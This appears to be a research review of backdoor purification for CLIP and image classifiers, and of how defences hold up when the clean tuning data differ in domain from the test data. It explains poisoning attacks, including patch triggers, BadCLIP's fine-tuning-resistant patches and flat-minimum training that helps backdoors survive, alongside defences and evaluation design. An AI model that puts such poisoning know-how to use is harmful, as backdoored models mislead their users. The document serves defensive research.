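# Testing backdoor defences when the clean tuning data and the test data come from different domains

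## Backdoors and the clean data used to remove them

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output the attacker chose. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a small patch in one corner of the picture, and the chosen output is a label, called the target class. The model's owner usually knows neither the trigger nor the target class, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor.

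Purification means changing an already trained model, or something attached to it, so that the trigger stops working. Most purification methods need a small set of clean examples to tune the model. Papers call these examples purification, auxiliary, clean or fine-tuning data. Researchers then check whether the trigger still works, mostly on test data of the same kind as the purification data. In practice, defenders can seldom count on such a match, and a defence that passes the matched test may do worse on other data.

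### How an attacker poisons CLIP

Much of the evidence concerns CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI trained on about 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP has an image encoder $f$, which turns an image into a vector, and a text encoder $g$, which turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training moves the vectors of an image and its caption closer together and those of unrelated images and captions further apart.

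To classify a picture, the user writes one caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana". CLIP then picks the class whose caption vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector, that is, the smallest angle to it:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k \; \cos\big(f(x),\, g(c_k)\big)$$

Here $c_k$ is the caption for class $k$. This method, called zero-shot classification, needs no labelled training images, and the user can change the list of classes by writing new captions.

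An attacker can exploit the same training process by poisoning, which means slipping doctored examples into the training data. In a typical case, from *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's released CLIP further on 500,000 image–caption pairs from Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a public collection of web images with their alt-text. In 1,500 of those pairs (0.3%), they added a trigger to the picture and replaced the caption with one for the target class, "banana". The doctored pictures have little in common except the trigger, so the easiest way for the image encoder to bring them close to their new captions is to treat the trigger as a sign of bananas. After this training, the encoder places a picture of a dog that carries the trigger close to the caption "a photo of a banana".

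*CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) measured how far a trigger moves an image's vector by comparing 500 images with their triggered copies, using the distance 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. The average distance was 0.4 in a clean CLIP model (a similarity of 0.8) and 1.62 in the poisoned model (a similarity of 0.19), so the poisoned encoder captured almost nothing in the triggered images besides the trigger.

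Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to study this attack on models of this type. They reached a 50% success rate by poisoning 0.01% of the training data, about 300 of 3 million images. Nobody reviews web-scraped pairs by hand before training, so they judged it likely that at least one attacker would get poisoned pairs into the data. They also explained why the attacker should vary the captions. With a single caption, training could satisfy its objective by moving the caption's vector towards the image's, without changing the image encoder. With many different captions, it is simpler to move the image's vector, which changes the image encoder as the attacker intends.

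### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Experiments report two numbers. Clean accuracy (CA, or ACC in some papers) is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Let $T$ be a test set of images $x$ with true labels $y$, let $t$ be the target class, and let $x \oplus \delta$ be the image $x$ with the trigger $\delta$ added. Then

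$$\text{CA} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in T : \hat{y}(x)=y\}|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in T : y\neq t,\ \hat{y}(x\oplus\delta)=t\}|}{|\{(x,y)\in T : y\neq t\}|}$$

The defender wants a high CA as well as a low ASR, because a defence could bring the ASR to zero by wrecking the model. In the banana case, with a simple patch as trigger, Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of 82.69%. The CA on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 object classes, rose from 62.01% before the poisoning to 63.04% after it, so an owner who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

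The condition $y \neq t$ excludes pictures that show the target class. If the target is "banana", a model that gives this label to a triggered picture of a banana is correct, and counting that as a successful attack would make a clean model look backdoored. Bansal and colleagues include this condition in their definition, while Zhang and colleagues mention only the proportion of poisoned images predicted as the target. On ImageNet the difference is negligible, since one class holds about 0.1% of the images. On OxfordPets, a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, even a perfect classifier would have an ASR of about 2.7% if the test included the target breed. Zhang and colleagues report values as low as 0.30% there, so they very probably excluded the target breed too.

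### What the defender can tune

A defender can purify CLIP by fine-tuning all of it, which means continuing to train both encoders on clean image–caption pairs. In prompt tuning, the defender instead freezes the model's weights and learns only a few extra input vectors.

With text prompts, learned vectors take the place of the hand-written words "a photo of a". If $V$ stands for these vectors and $n_k$ for the name of class $k$, the model's probability for that class becomes

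$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\, g(V, n_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(f(x),\, g(V, n_j))/\tau\big)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how strongly the probabilities favour the most similar caption. The defender adjusts $V$ until clean labelled images get a high probability for their true class. The image encoder stays as the attacker left it, so a triggered picture still lands in the same place. What moves is the caption vectors, and with them the boundaries between classes. Visual prompts work on the other side of the model: the learned vectors enter the image encoder alongside the pieces of the picture, so the image vector itself changes.

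Prompt tuning trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and can use less data. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, their visual prompts had 0.34 million trainable parameters and used 16,000 labelled ImageNet pictures, while full fine-tuning adjusted 126 million parameters on 250,000 image–caption pairs. Ordinary prompt tuning is not a defence on its own, because clean pictures contain no trigger and so cannot be used alone to train the prompt to ignore it. Prompt-based defences therefore extend the training objective to encourage this.

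### The attacks that recur

The same few attacks appear in most of the experiments:

- BadNets adds a small patch to the picture, 16 by 16 pixels in the CLIP experiments.
- Blended mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture, typically at 20% strength.
- SIG adds its pattern only to training images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.
- WaNet warps the picture slightly and adds nothing to it.
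- ISSBA, which some papers call SSBA, uses a neural network to hide a text string in each image, so the trigger differs from one image to the next.
- TrojVQA puts one trigger in the image and another in the text, and works only when both are present.
- BadCLIP optimises a patch so that even an unpoisoned CLIP places triggered pictures closer to the target class.

BadCLIP is the hardest of these to remove by fine-tuning. Liang, Zhu and colleagues designed it to resist fine-tuning (*BadCLIP*, 2024). They reasoned that clean fine-tuning works because the clean pairs contradict the poisoned ones, since real bananas look nothing like a dog with a patch on it. They therefore optimised the patch until the vectors of triggered pictures resembled those of real bananas, which reduces the contradiction. The attack is still a standard test. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space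 Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) includes both BadCLIP and TrojVQA, and reports an ASR of 98.80% for BadCLIP on undefended ImageNet classification.

Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023) also used the name *BadCLIP*, for a different attack, and they note the coincidence. Their attack leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and plants the backdoor in the prompt. A small network generates a prompt from each image, so the trigger alters the text vectors as well as the image vector. From here on, "BadCLIP" means the attack by Liang and colleagues, and "trigger-aware BadCLIP" means the one by Bai and colleagues. *BadCLIP++* (2026) is a later attack on the same kind of model.

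### Training data, purification data and data in use

Three sets of data matter for a purified model: the data used to train and poison it, the purification data, and the data it is applied to in use, which the test set represents. With a small classifier, a researcher can draw all three from one labelled dataset, which makes the distinction between them easy to miss.

For CLIP, the three are rarely the same, and experiments that look alike differ in which ones match. *Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) purifies CLIP with learned text prompts, and its main experiment uses the same data sources as Zhang and colleagues' main experiment. CleanCLIP (Bansal and colleagues) instead fine-tunes the whole model on image–caption pairs.

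| Main experiment | Poisoned on | Purification data | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | CC3M, about 3 million pairs | 100,000 CC3M pairs | ImageNet |
| Zhang and colleagues | 500,000 CC3M pairs | 16 ImageNet images per class | ImageNet |
| Kong and colleagues | 500,000 CC3M pairs | 16 ImageNet images per class | ImageNet |

In a strictly matched test, the test data come from the same distribution as the purification data. The two prompt-tuning experiments meet that condition, but the CleanCLIP experiment does not, because its purification data match the poisoned training data and its test images come from elsewhere. An ASR on ImageNet can therefore describe a defender whose purification data match the test images or one whose data do not.

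The relation between training data and purification data also matters when designing attacks. Liang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the defender's clean data but can guess what the data are like, because a defender who wants to keep the model accurate will choose data close to the original training set. This assumption is reasonable for a defender who fine-tunes on web captions, but less obviously so for a hospital with a few hundred scans.

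Defenders often cannot choose where their clean data come from. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the original CLIP's training data are closed to outsiders, and many other models rest on proprietary or mixed collections that nobody outside the developer could reconstruct. Where the training data are partly public, searching them for a few hundred poisoned pairs is impractical. A substitute such as CC3M is easy to get, but its pictures and captions may have little to do with the model's task. Data from the task may be private or scarce, as in medical imaging, rare disease recognition and industrial inspection.

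Kong and colleagues note that people apply pre-trained models of this kind to many tasks, whose data may differ considerably. A defender who purifies the model once, before passing it on, cannot know all of these tasks. Defenders may not even know whether their clean data is clean. Bansal and colleagues had to assume that the copy of CC3M they downloaded in January 2022 contained no poison, though they granted that attackers could feasibly poison such datasets.

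### Domain shift

Domain shift is a difference between the distribution of the purification data and that of the data in use. In symbols, with $x$ for an input and $y$ for its class,

$$p_{\text{purification}}(x, y) \neq p_{\text{use}}(x, y)$$

Papers on backdoors generally use the term "domain shift" loosely. Kong and colleagues, for instance, refer to clean data with a domain shift to the dataset of the downstream task, but don't specify what shifts. The inputs can change, the classes can change, or both can, and the difference matters for the results.

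In a cross-domain test, the classes stay the same but the pictures within each class look different. For example, a defender might tune a model on photographs of a thousand kinds of object, and the model might then have to classify pencil sketches of the same thousand kinds. In a cross-dataset test, the defender tunes on one set of classes and the model has to sort pictures into another, such as breeds of dog. In practice the pictures change too, since a new dataset has its own sources and style. An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of outputs, so it needs a new final layer for a cross-dataset test, whereas CLIP only needs the user to write new captions.

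In a narrower case between these, the purification data come from the same dataset but lack some of its classes. The most interesting version is a missing target class. For example, if a backdoor makes the model label images containing the trigger as bananas, the defender must remove it without any pictures of bananas. Zhang and colleagues test their defence separately with a missing target class, a new dataset and a new domain. Bai and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions for the attacker, whose data may differ from the victim's in classes, dataset or domain.

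Changing the classes affects the attack as well as the defence. ImageNet has a "banana" class but OxfordPets does not, so a test on pets needs a backdoor with a different target, and Zhang and colleagues used the samoyed. The two tests therefore measure the attack success rate (ASR) of different backdoors, which can differ even before any defence is applied. For BadNets, the ASR before defence was 82.69% on ImageNet and 86.83% on OxfordPets.

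## Why a defence that works on matched data can fail on shifted data

Clean data contain no triggers. When a defender tunes a backdoored model on them, the training loss depends only on how well the model handles ordinary inputs, and a model can handle these perfectly while still responding to the trigger. Tuning therefore removes a backdoor only as a side effect of other changes to the model. Those changes depend on the clean data, so they may suppress the backdoor less effectively on inputs from a different domain.

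Wei, Liu and Zha (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, wrote down the objective that a defender who knew the trigger would minimise:

$$\min_\theta \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\big[\ell(h_\theta(x),\, y)\big]}_{\text{clean loss}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\big[\ell(h_\theta(x\oplus\delta),\, t)\big]}_{\text{backdoor loss}}$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $D$ is the clean data and $\ell$ is the classification loss. As before, $\delta$ is the trigger and $t$ is the target class. The backdoor loss is low when the trigger works, so it has a minus sign, and minimising the objective raises it. A real defender does not know $\delta$ or $t$ and can compute only the clean loss.

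Even a large amount of matched clean data may leave the backdoor in place. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tuned a backdoored retriever, the component that finds documents for a language model to use in its answers, on 27,500 clean examples from the retriever's official training data. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, answers to triggered questions still scored about 29 to 30 points below answers to clean ones. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) fine-tuned a text classifier built on a version of the language model BERT that had been poisoned during pre-training. The fine-tuned classifier had an accuracy of 94.0% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.1%.

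### Tangled features

Plain tuning sometimes works. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) studied when it does in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. They planted backdoors in ResNet-18, a small image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. They varied the poisoning rate, the share of training images that the attacker doctors. A network like this has a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns the image into a vector, and a final linear layer $w$, which turns the vector into a score for each class.

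At a poisoning rate of 10% or more, retraining only the final layer brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same method left an average ASR of 90.91%, no better than the 89.94% without any defence, while fine-tuning the whole network left an average ASR of 74.36%.

Min and colleagues explain the difference by where the triggered images fall in feature space. In their plots for the Blended attack, the triggered images formed a separate cluster at 10% poisoning, which a new final layer can separate from the target class. At 1%, they lay among the clean images of the target class, so a final layer that recognises that class tends to classify the triggered images as part of it too.

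Such plots can mislead because they reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, but an experiment supports the explanation. Min and colleagues replaced the final layer with a random one, froze it and retrained only the feature extractor, which forced the features to change. The average ASR at the low poisoning rates fell to 15.11%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 94.68% to 91.81%.

Their defence, Feature Shift Tuning (FST), aims for the same change at a lower cost in accuracy:

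$$\min_{\theta,\,w} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\big[\ell(w^\top \phi_\theta(x),\, y)\big] + \alpha\,\langle w, w_0\rangle \qquad \text{subject to } \|w\|_2 = \|w_0\|_2$$

In this formula, $w_0$ is the final layer as the attacker left it, and $\theta$ now stands for the extractor's weights. The inner product $\langle w, w_0\rangle$ is large when the old and new layers point the same way, so the penalty pushes them apart. The extractor must then supply different features for the model to keep classifying clean images correctly. The constraint on the size of $w$ stops the optimiser from lowering the penalty just by making the weights larger.

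With 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set as purification data, FST cut the average ASR from 87.81% to 0.52% at poisoning rates of 5% and below, while clean accuracy fell from 94.06% to 93.07%. At poisoning rates of 10% to 30%, no ASR exceeded 3.33%.

FST never uses the trigger. Min and colleagues wanted to separate backdoor features from clean ones, but they couldn't observe backdoor features without triggered images, so they used the old final layer as a stand-in. The clean data determine which new features the extractor learns. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, using a random final layer to force a change of features was less reliable. The ASR rose again as tuning went on, and Min and colleagues suggest that the model was gradually recovering its backdoor features. FST kept the ASR low on the same dataset.

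### Too close to the backdoored weights

Wei, Liu and Zha looked at the weights instead. They fine-tuned backdoored classifiers on all the clean samples they had, so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. They then followed a straight line from the backdoored weights $\theta_0$ through the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ and out the other side:

$$\theta(r) = \theta_0 + r\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0), \qquad 0 \le r \le 2$$

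For three of the four attacks, the clean loss fell steadily between $r=0$ and $r=1$ while the backdoor loss stayed flat, so fine-tuning improved the model but left the backdoor intact. Beyond $r=1$, the backdoor loss climbed and the ASR dropped sharply, with little harm to the clean loss. Fine-tuning had therefore moved the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough. Wei and colleagues call the area around $\theta_0$ where the trigger still works the "backdoor region".

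They give a rough mathematical reason. Suppose that poisoned training left $\theta_0$ at a local minimum of the backdoor loss $L_{\text{bd}}$. Close to that point,

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta(r)) - L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_0) \approx \frac{r^2}{2}\,(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_0)^\top H\,(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_0)$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the backdoor loss curves in each direction. The loss therefore grows with the square of the distance along the line. The formula also implies that direction matters: a long move along a flat direction of $H$ does the backdoor no harm. The purification data determine the direction in which plain fine-tuning moves, and nothing in the clean loss favours a direction in which the backdoor loss is steep.

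An attacker can exploit this by training the model into a flat minimum. When Wei and colleagues did this with BadNets, the attack success rate after plain fine-tuning rose from 26.3% at their mildest setting to 71.24% at their strongest.

Their own defence, Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3), makes distance the goal. It moves a chosen subset of the weights, $\theta_s$, as far as possible from their starting values $\theta_{0,s}$ and adds a penalty whenever the clean loss exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

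$$\min_{\theta} \; -\|\theta_s - \theta_{0,s}\|_F + \lambda \max\big(0,\, L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) - \epsilon\big) \qquad \text{subject to } \|\theta_s\|_F = \|\theta_{0,s}\|_F$$

In the experiments, $\theta_s$ consists of the weights of the linear layers. The constraint keeps their overall size fixed, because scaling them up would increase the distance without changing many predictions. The supplement to *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2025) describes FST as a special case of D3, with $\epsilon$ set to zero and a different measure of distance.

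Against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, all at 10% poisoning, the averages were:

| | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.04% | 96.91% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.09% | 38.86% |
| D3 | 91.93% | 0.46% |

The fine-tuning average covers a wide range, from 1.48% for BadNets to 96.11% for Blended. The Blended result conflicts with that of Min and colleagues, who found that plain fine-tuning removed this attack at the same poisoning rate, so poisoning rate alone evidently doesn't determine whether fine-tuning works. Min and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both mixed in the pattern at 20% strength, but they used different versions of ResNet-18 and different amounts of clean data. Min and colleagues also tried several learning rates, while Wei and colleagues used the standard configuration of BackdoorBench, a shared test platform. A higher learning rate can move the weights further,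 which would fit the distance explanation, but neither team isolated the cause.

The setting $\lambda$ controls how much D3 prioritises clean accuracy, and therefore how far it moves the weights. Averaged over three attacks, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 40 increased clean accuracy from 90.02% to 92.49%, but also increased the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.16% to 9.40%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, and so has a reason to choose the riskier setting.

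A low ASR is also weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. According to *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), attackers can reactivate backdoors in purified models just by querying them, because these models differ too little from the original backdoored models.

### How the protection can weaken on new data

In their main experiments, both teams took purification and test images from the same dataset. Their results show that purification depends on indirect changes to features and weights, but not how well those changes carry over to another domain. The changes could fail to carry over in several ways.

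The model may have learnt to resist the trigger only when the input also has features found in the purification data. For example, a model tuned on photographs might come to rely on colour and texture strongly enough to outweigh a patch. A pencil sketch has little of either, so the patch could influence the prediction again.

Some defences depend by design on the domain of the clean tuning data. *UNIT* approximates each neuron's normal range of activity and suppresses values far above it. Ranges estimated from photographs may not suit sketches. A neuron's limit could be too high to stop the trigger, or low enough to cut off useful signals.

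The closest measurement comes from *BDFirewall* (2025), a defence that cleans inputs without changing the model. One of its stages reconstructs the trigger pattern by treating the picture's ordinary features as noise, which requires a network that has learnt those features. Training this network on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10, the dataset under test, raised the average ASR over 11 attacks by 1.14% and lowered clean accuracy by 5.31%. ASR rose most for Blended, SIG and an attack with a low-frequency pattern. Both changes support the argument, but the rise in ASR was small, and the two datasets are similar in style.

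A defence may also fail on shifted data even if it weakens the trigger equally in every domain, because predictions on unfamiliar images are easier to override. A classifier trained on photographs usually scores the correct class above the others by a smaller margin on a sketch than on a photograph, so a trigger too weak to change the prediction on a photograph may still change it on a sketch. This explanation is inferred from how classifiers work, and none of the experiments above measured these margins.

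Tuning can also damage features that the model needs. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce accuracy somewhat in large models, and warn that robust tuning must protect what a model learnt in pre-training. In their tests on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, retraining the feature extractor while keeping a random final layer frozen cut the ASR to 0.01%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.22% to 71.51%. FST kept clean accuracy at 79.67%.

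D3 carries a similar risk because it moves the weights far from their starting point, and they can then overfit a small purification set. After a BadNets attack, its clean accuracy was 90.77% with 5% of the training data and 88.57% with 1%. Accuracy in a matched test falls only if the model loses features that the test images need, so a defence tuned and tested on photographs could remove features that matter only for sketches without lowering the measured accuracy.

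Shifted data can also help the defender. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, found that data the model had not been trained on sometimes removed a backdoor better than its training data, for example with plain fine-tuning against Blended. They suggest this is probably because unfamiliar data push the weights further from the backdoored state, which agrees with the results for D3. But clean accuracy fell as the data became less like the training set, and the ASR sometimes rose for attacks that the training data already handled well.

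Tuning gives the weights this extra push only when the purification data are unfamiliar to the model. If the defender tunes on familiar photographs and then applies the model to sketches, the weights move no further than in a matched test, so the shift has only drawbacks.

Changing the data source does not always cause a large shift. D3 worked almost as well with 2,500 synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, leaving an ASR of 1.11% for BadNets and 0.20% for Blended. Those images came from a generative model built to imitate the original dataset, so the result is weak evidence of how well D3 works with purification data of a different kind.

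### An illustration with margins

A simple model shows how small changes can combine. Let $z_k(x)$ be the score that the classifier gives class $k$ for image $x$. The clean margin $m$ is the lead of the true class $y$ over the target class $t$, and the trigger's push $u$ is the amount by which the trigger reduces that lead:

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - z_t(x), \qquad u(x) = m(x) - m(x\oplus\delta)$$

Leaving other classes aside, the attack succeeds when $u > m$. Now suppose that every image gets the same push and that margins follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1. Then

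$$\text{ASR} = P(m < u) = \Phi(u - \mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numbers below are invented for illustration and come from no experiment.

| Trigger's push | ASR on familiar images (mean margin 5) | ASR on unfamiliar images (mean margin 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10, without a defence | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 3, after the defence | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| 4, if the defence carries over only in part | 15.9% | 69.1% |

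The defence looks successful on matched data, where the ASR is 2.3%. On unfamiliar images, the same weakened trigger succeeds 30.9% of the time because the margins are smaller. If the push also rises from 3 to 4 on these images, the ASR reaches 69.1%. The smaller margins alone add 28.6 percentage points and the stronger push alone adds 13.6, but together they add 66.8, because they bring the typical margin and the push close enough that a small change in either affects the outcome for many images.

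The undefended model's ASR can't be used to predict this failure, because it is close to 100% on both kinds of image: a push of 10 exceeds nearly every margin. Clean accuracy is of little help either, since the model mistakes only about 0.02% of clean images for the target class even when the mean margin is 3.5.

Very low ASRs on matched data can also hide differences between defences. If one defence cuts the push to 2 and another cuts it to 1, their ASRs are 0.13% and 0.003% on familiar images, which most readers would call a tie, but 6.7% and 0.6% on unfamiliar images.

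The assumption of a constant push is crude. For CLIP, the scores are cosine similarities divided by the constant $\tau$, so the push has an exact form. Write $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ for the image and caption vectors scaled to length one, with $\hat g_k$ for the caption of class $k$:

$$u(x) = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\big(\hat f(x) - \hat f(x\oplus\delta)\big)\cdot\big(\hat g_y - \hat g_t\big)$$

The first bracket is how far and in what direction the trigger moves the image vector, which can differ between a photograph and a sketch. Learned text prompts change only the second bracket, visual prompts change the first, and fine-tuning both encoders changes both brackets.

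The push also depends on the margin when the trigger is very strong. The poisoned encoder that Bansal and colleagues examined captured little besides the trigger, so the clean margin hardly mattered. The margin starts to matter once a defence has restored part of the image's content, as in the illustration.

### Measurements that would identify the cause

The ASR alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because a larger push and a smaller margin both raise it. Researchers who plant their own backdoors know the trigger, so they can run each test image through the model with and without it and record $m$ and $u$ directly. Doing this on both domains, before and after purification, would give different patterns:

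| Cause of a higher ASR on the new domain | Push after purification | Clean margin |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to the trigger did not carry over | Larger than on the old domain | About the same |
| The images are unfamiliar | About the same | Smaller, even before purification |
| Tuning removed useful features | About the same | Smaller only after purification |

Several causes may act together, and the measurements would show how much each contributes. Tuning can shrink or stretch all of a model's scores without changing any prediction, so researchers should compare the ratio of push to margin as well as the raw values. For CLIP, Zhang and colleagues track a related property, perturbation resistivity, which is how well an image's vector withstands disturbances to the image.

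To test whether lost features cause the failure, researchers could also apply the same tuning to a model without a backdoor. If that model's clean accuracy and margins fall by the same amount on the new domain, the tuning causes the drop regardless of the attack.

To test whether unfamiliar purification data help by moving the weights further, researchers would need to tune copies of one backdoored model on familiar and unfamiliar sets of equal size, measure how far each copy's weights moved, and test all the copies on the same triggered images. Because weights can move a long way without removing the backdoor, the researchers would also need to measure the backdoor loss along each path, as Wei, Liu and Zha did for plain fine-tuning.

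## How a cross-domain test is set up

A cross-domain test compares a backdoored model before and after purification, both on images like the purification data (domain A) and on images of another kind (domain B). The trigger, the target class and the class names stay the same. In most CLIP experiments, domain A is ImageNet photographs and domain B is a variant of ImageNet, such as a set of sketches.

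### The procedure

1. Poison the model, for example by training CLIP further on web pairs that include poisoned ones. For most attacks, Kong and colleagues draw the poisoned captions at random from 80 templates supplied with CLIP. Zhang and colleagues train for five epochs, with a learning rate that starts at 0.000001.
2. Prepare the test images. Each domain needs a clean set and a copy of it with the trigger added, leaving out pictures of the target class. If the attack places its patch at random, save the positions so that every model receives identical images.
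3. Measure clean accuracy (CA) and attack success rate (ASR) on both domains before any defence. The CA should be close to that of the model before poisoning, and the ASR should be high. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, SSBA reached only 41.66% on undefended ImageNet classification, against 98.81% for BadCLIP, so a low ASR after purification means less for SSBA.
4. Purify the model on images from domain A only. After this step, nothing in the model or the prompts may change.
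5. Measure CA and ASR again on the same images.

The procedure measures two rates on two domains, before and after purification, which gives eight numbers. The domain A results are needed to tell whether a high ASR on domain B comes from the change of domain or from a defence that never worked.

### Four test designs

Researchers use this procedure with different choices of data, which suit different questions.

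| Design | Purification data | Test data | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain | ImageNet photographs | Sketches of the same classes | Does the protection hold when the pictures look different? |
| Cross-dataset | ImageNet photographs | Pet photographs, sorted by breed | Does it hold for a task with other classes? |
| Missing target class | ImageNet without bananas | ImageNet with bananas | Does the defender need pictures of the target class? |
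| Foreign purification data | Pictures from another source | The model's original domain | Can the defender borrow data from elsewhere? |

In their cross-dataset test, Zhang and colleagues used "accordion" as the target class on Caltech101 and "samoyed" on OxfordPets. Both are also ImageNet classes, so a defender who tunes on all of ImageNet has pictures of the target class. A low attack success rate (ASR) in this test therefore doesn't show that the defence would work for a target class missing from the tuning data.

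In the missing-class design, the defender removes the pictures of bananas, but the caption "a photo of a banana" may remain among the possible answers during tuning. If it does, "banana" is the wrong answer for every training picture, and tuning pushes all of them away from it. That could lower the ASR even if the model responds to the trigger as before. Researchers should therefore report whether they kept the caption, or run the test with and without it.

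Wei and colleagues used the reverse design in their study of auxiliary data. They trained classifiers on 95% of a dataset, then purified them with the remaining 5%, synthetic images, images with altered brightness or, for CIFAR-10, ImageNet pictures shrunk to the same size. They tested every purified model in the original domain. A defender can use such an experiment to choose tuning data, but not to predict how the purified model will perform on sketches.

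Some comparisons mix designs. Zhang and colleagues tuned their own prompts on ImageNet but tuned CleanCLIP on CC3M, then tested both on variants of ImageNet. The two defences therefore faced different domain shifts on the same test images.

### The four ImageNet variants

Both prompt-tuning teams tested on the same four datasets, which other researchers had built to study ordinary classifiers.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Images per class | Content |
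|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | New photographs, collected like the originals |
| ImageNet-Sketch | about 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | Sketches |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | 150 on average | Art, cartoons, toys and other renditions |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | 37.5 on average | Photographs that a standard classifier got wrong |

ImageNet-V2 is closest to the original ImageNet. Its makers repeated ImageNet's collection process and, according to *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), used Flickr photographs uploaded during the same period. For each class, crowd workers selected the candidate pictures that showed it. *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (2022) describes three versions. One is designed to match how often workers selected the original ImageNet pictures, one uses pictures that at least 70% of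 workers selected, and one uses the ten most-selected pictures in each class. Researchers should name the version they use, since the most-selected pictures are likely to be the easiest.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which introduced the dataset, reported that a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, scored 76.1% on the original test set and 63.3% on the version with matched selection rates. Part of this drop may come from how the pictures were selected. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) puts the usual drop at 11 to 14 points and cites an estimate that correcting for statistical bias leaves only 3.6 points. Some labels are also wrong. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset by Model Consensus* (2021) corrected 2.9% of the labels and removed 5.2% of the images.

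ImageNet-V2 is better seen as a second matched test with slightly harder pictures. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a test of change over time, but its photographs come from the same upload period as the original ImageNet's. A low attack success rate (ASR) on ImageNet-V2 is weak evidence that a defence would work on a different kind of image.

ImageNet-Sketch is a much larger change. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built it to match the ImageNet validation set in categories and scale, but with sketch-like pictures. They were concerned that classifiers rely on colour and local texture instead of the overall structure of the image. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) lists an accuracy of 12.04% on ImageNet-Sketch for AlexNet, an early neural network for image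 classification, trained on ImageNet photographs.

ImageNet-R, where R stands for "renditions", covers a wider range of styles. The original ImageNet annotators were told to accept only photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues collected renditions instead, searching mainly Flickr for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo" and "toy". Crowd workers picked out the correct images, and graduate students checked their selections. The team kept only 200 classes, partly because some objects have few renditions (strawberries were easier to find than radiators) and partly because people can't reliably tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. A ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of the renditions, but only 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures from the same 200 classes.

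ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from an earlier collection, apparently ImageNet-Sketch. Good results on both datasets are therefore not fully independent evidence.

ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs that are hard for classifiers. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded pictures from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50. They cropped each picture in ten ways and discarded it if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the true class more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they shortlisted at most 15 pictures for each confusion between two classes, then chose clear pictures from the shortlist by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures, of which 8,925 passed the filter, 1,452 reached the shortlist and 80 entered the dataset.

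A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A, while ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal pictures of these classes. The team estimated human accuracy at about 90%. Because the filter kept pictures that a classifier got wrong, the clean margins are probably small or negative for many of them, which makes it easier for even a weakened trigger to succeed. Results on ImageNet-A therefore reflect both a change of data and deliberate selection for difficulty.

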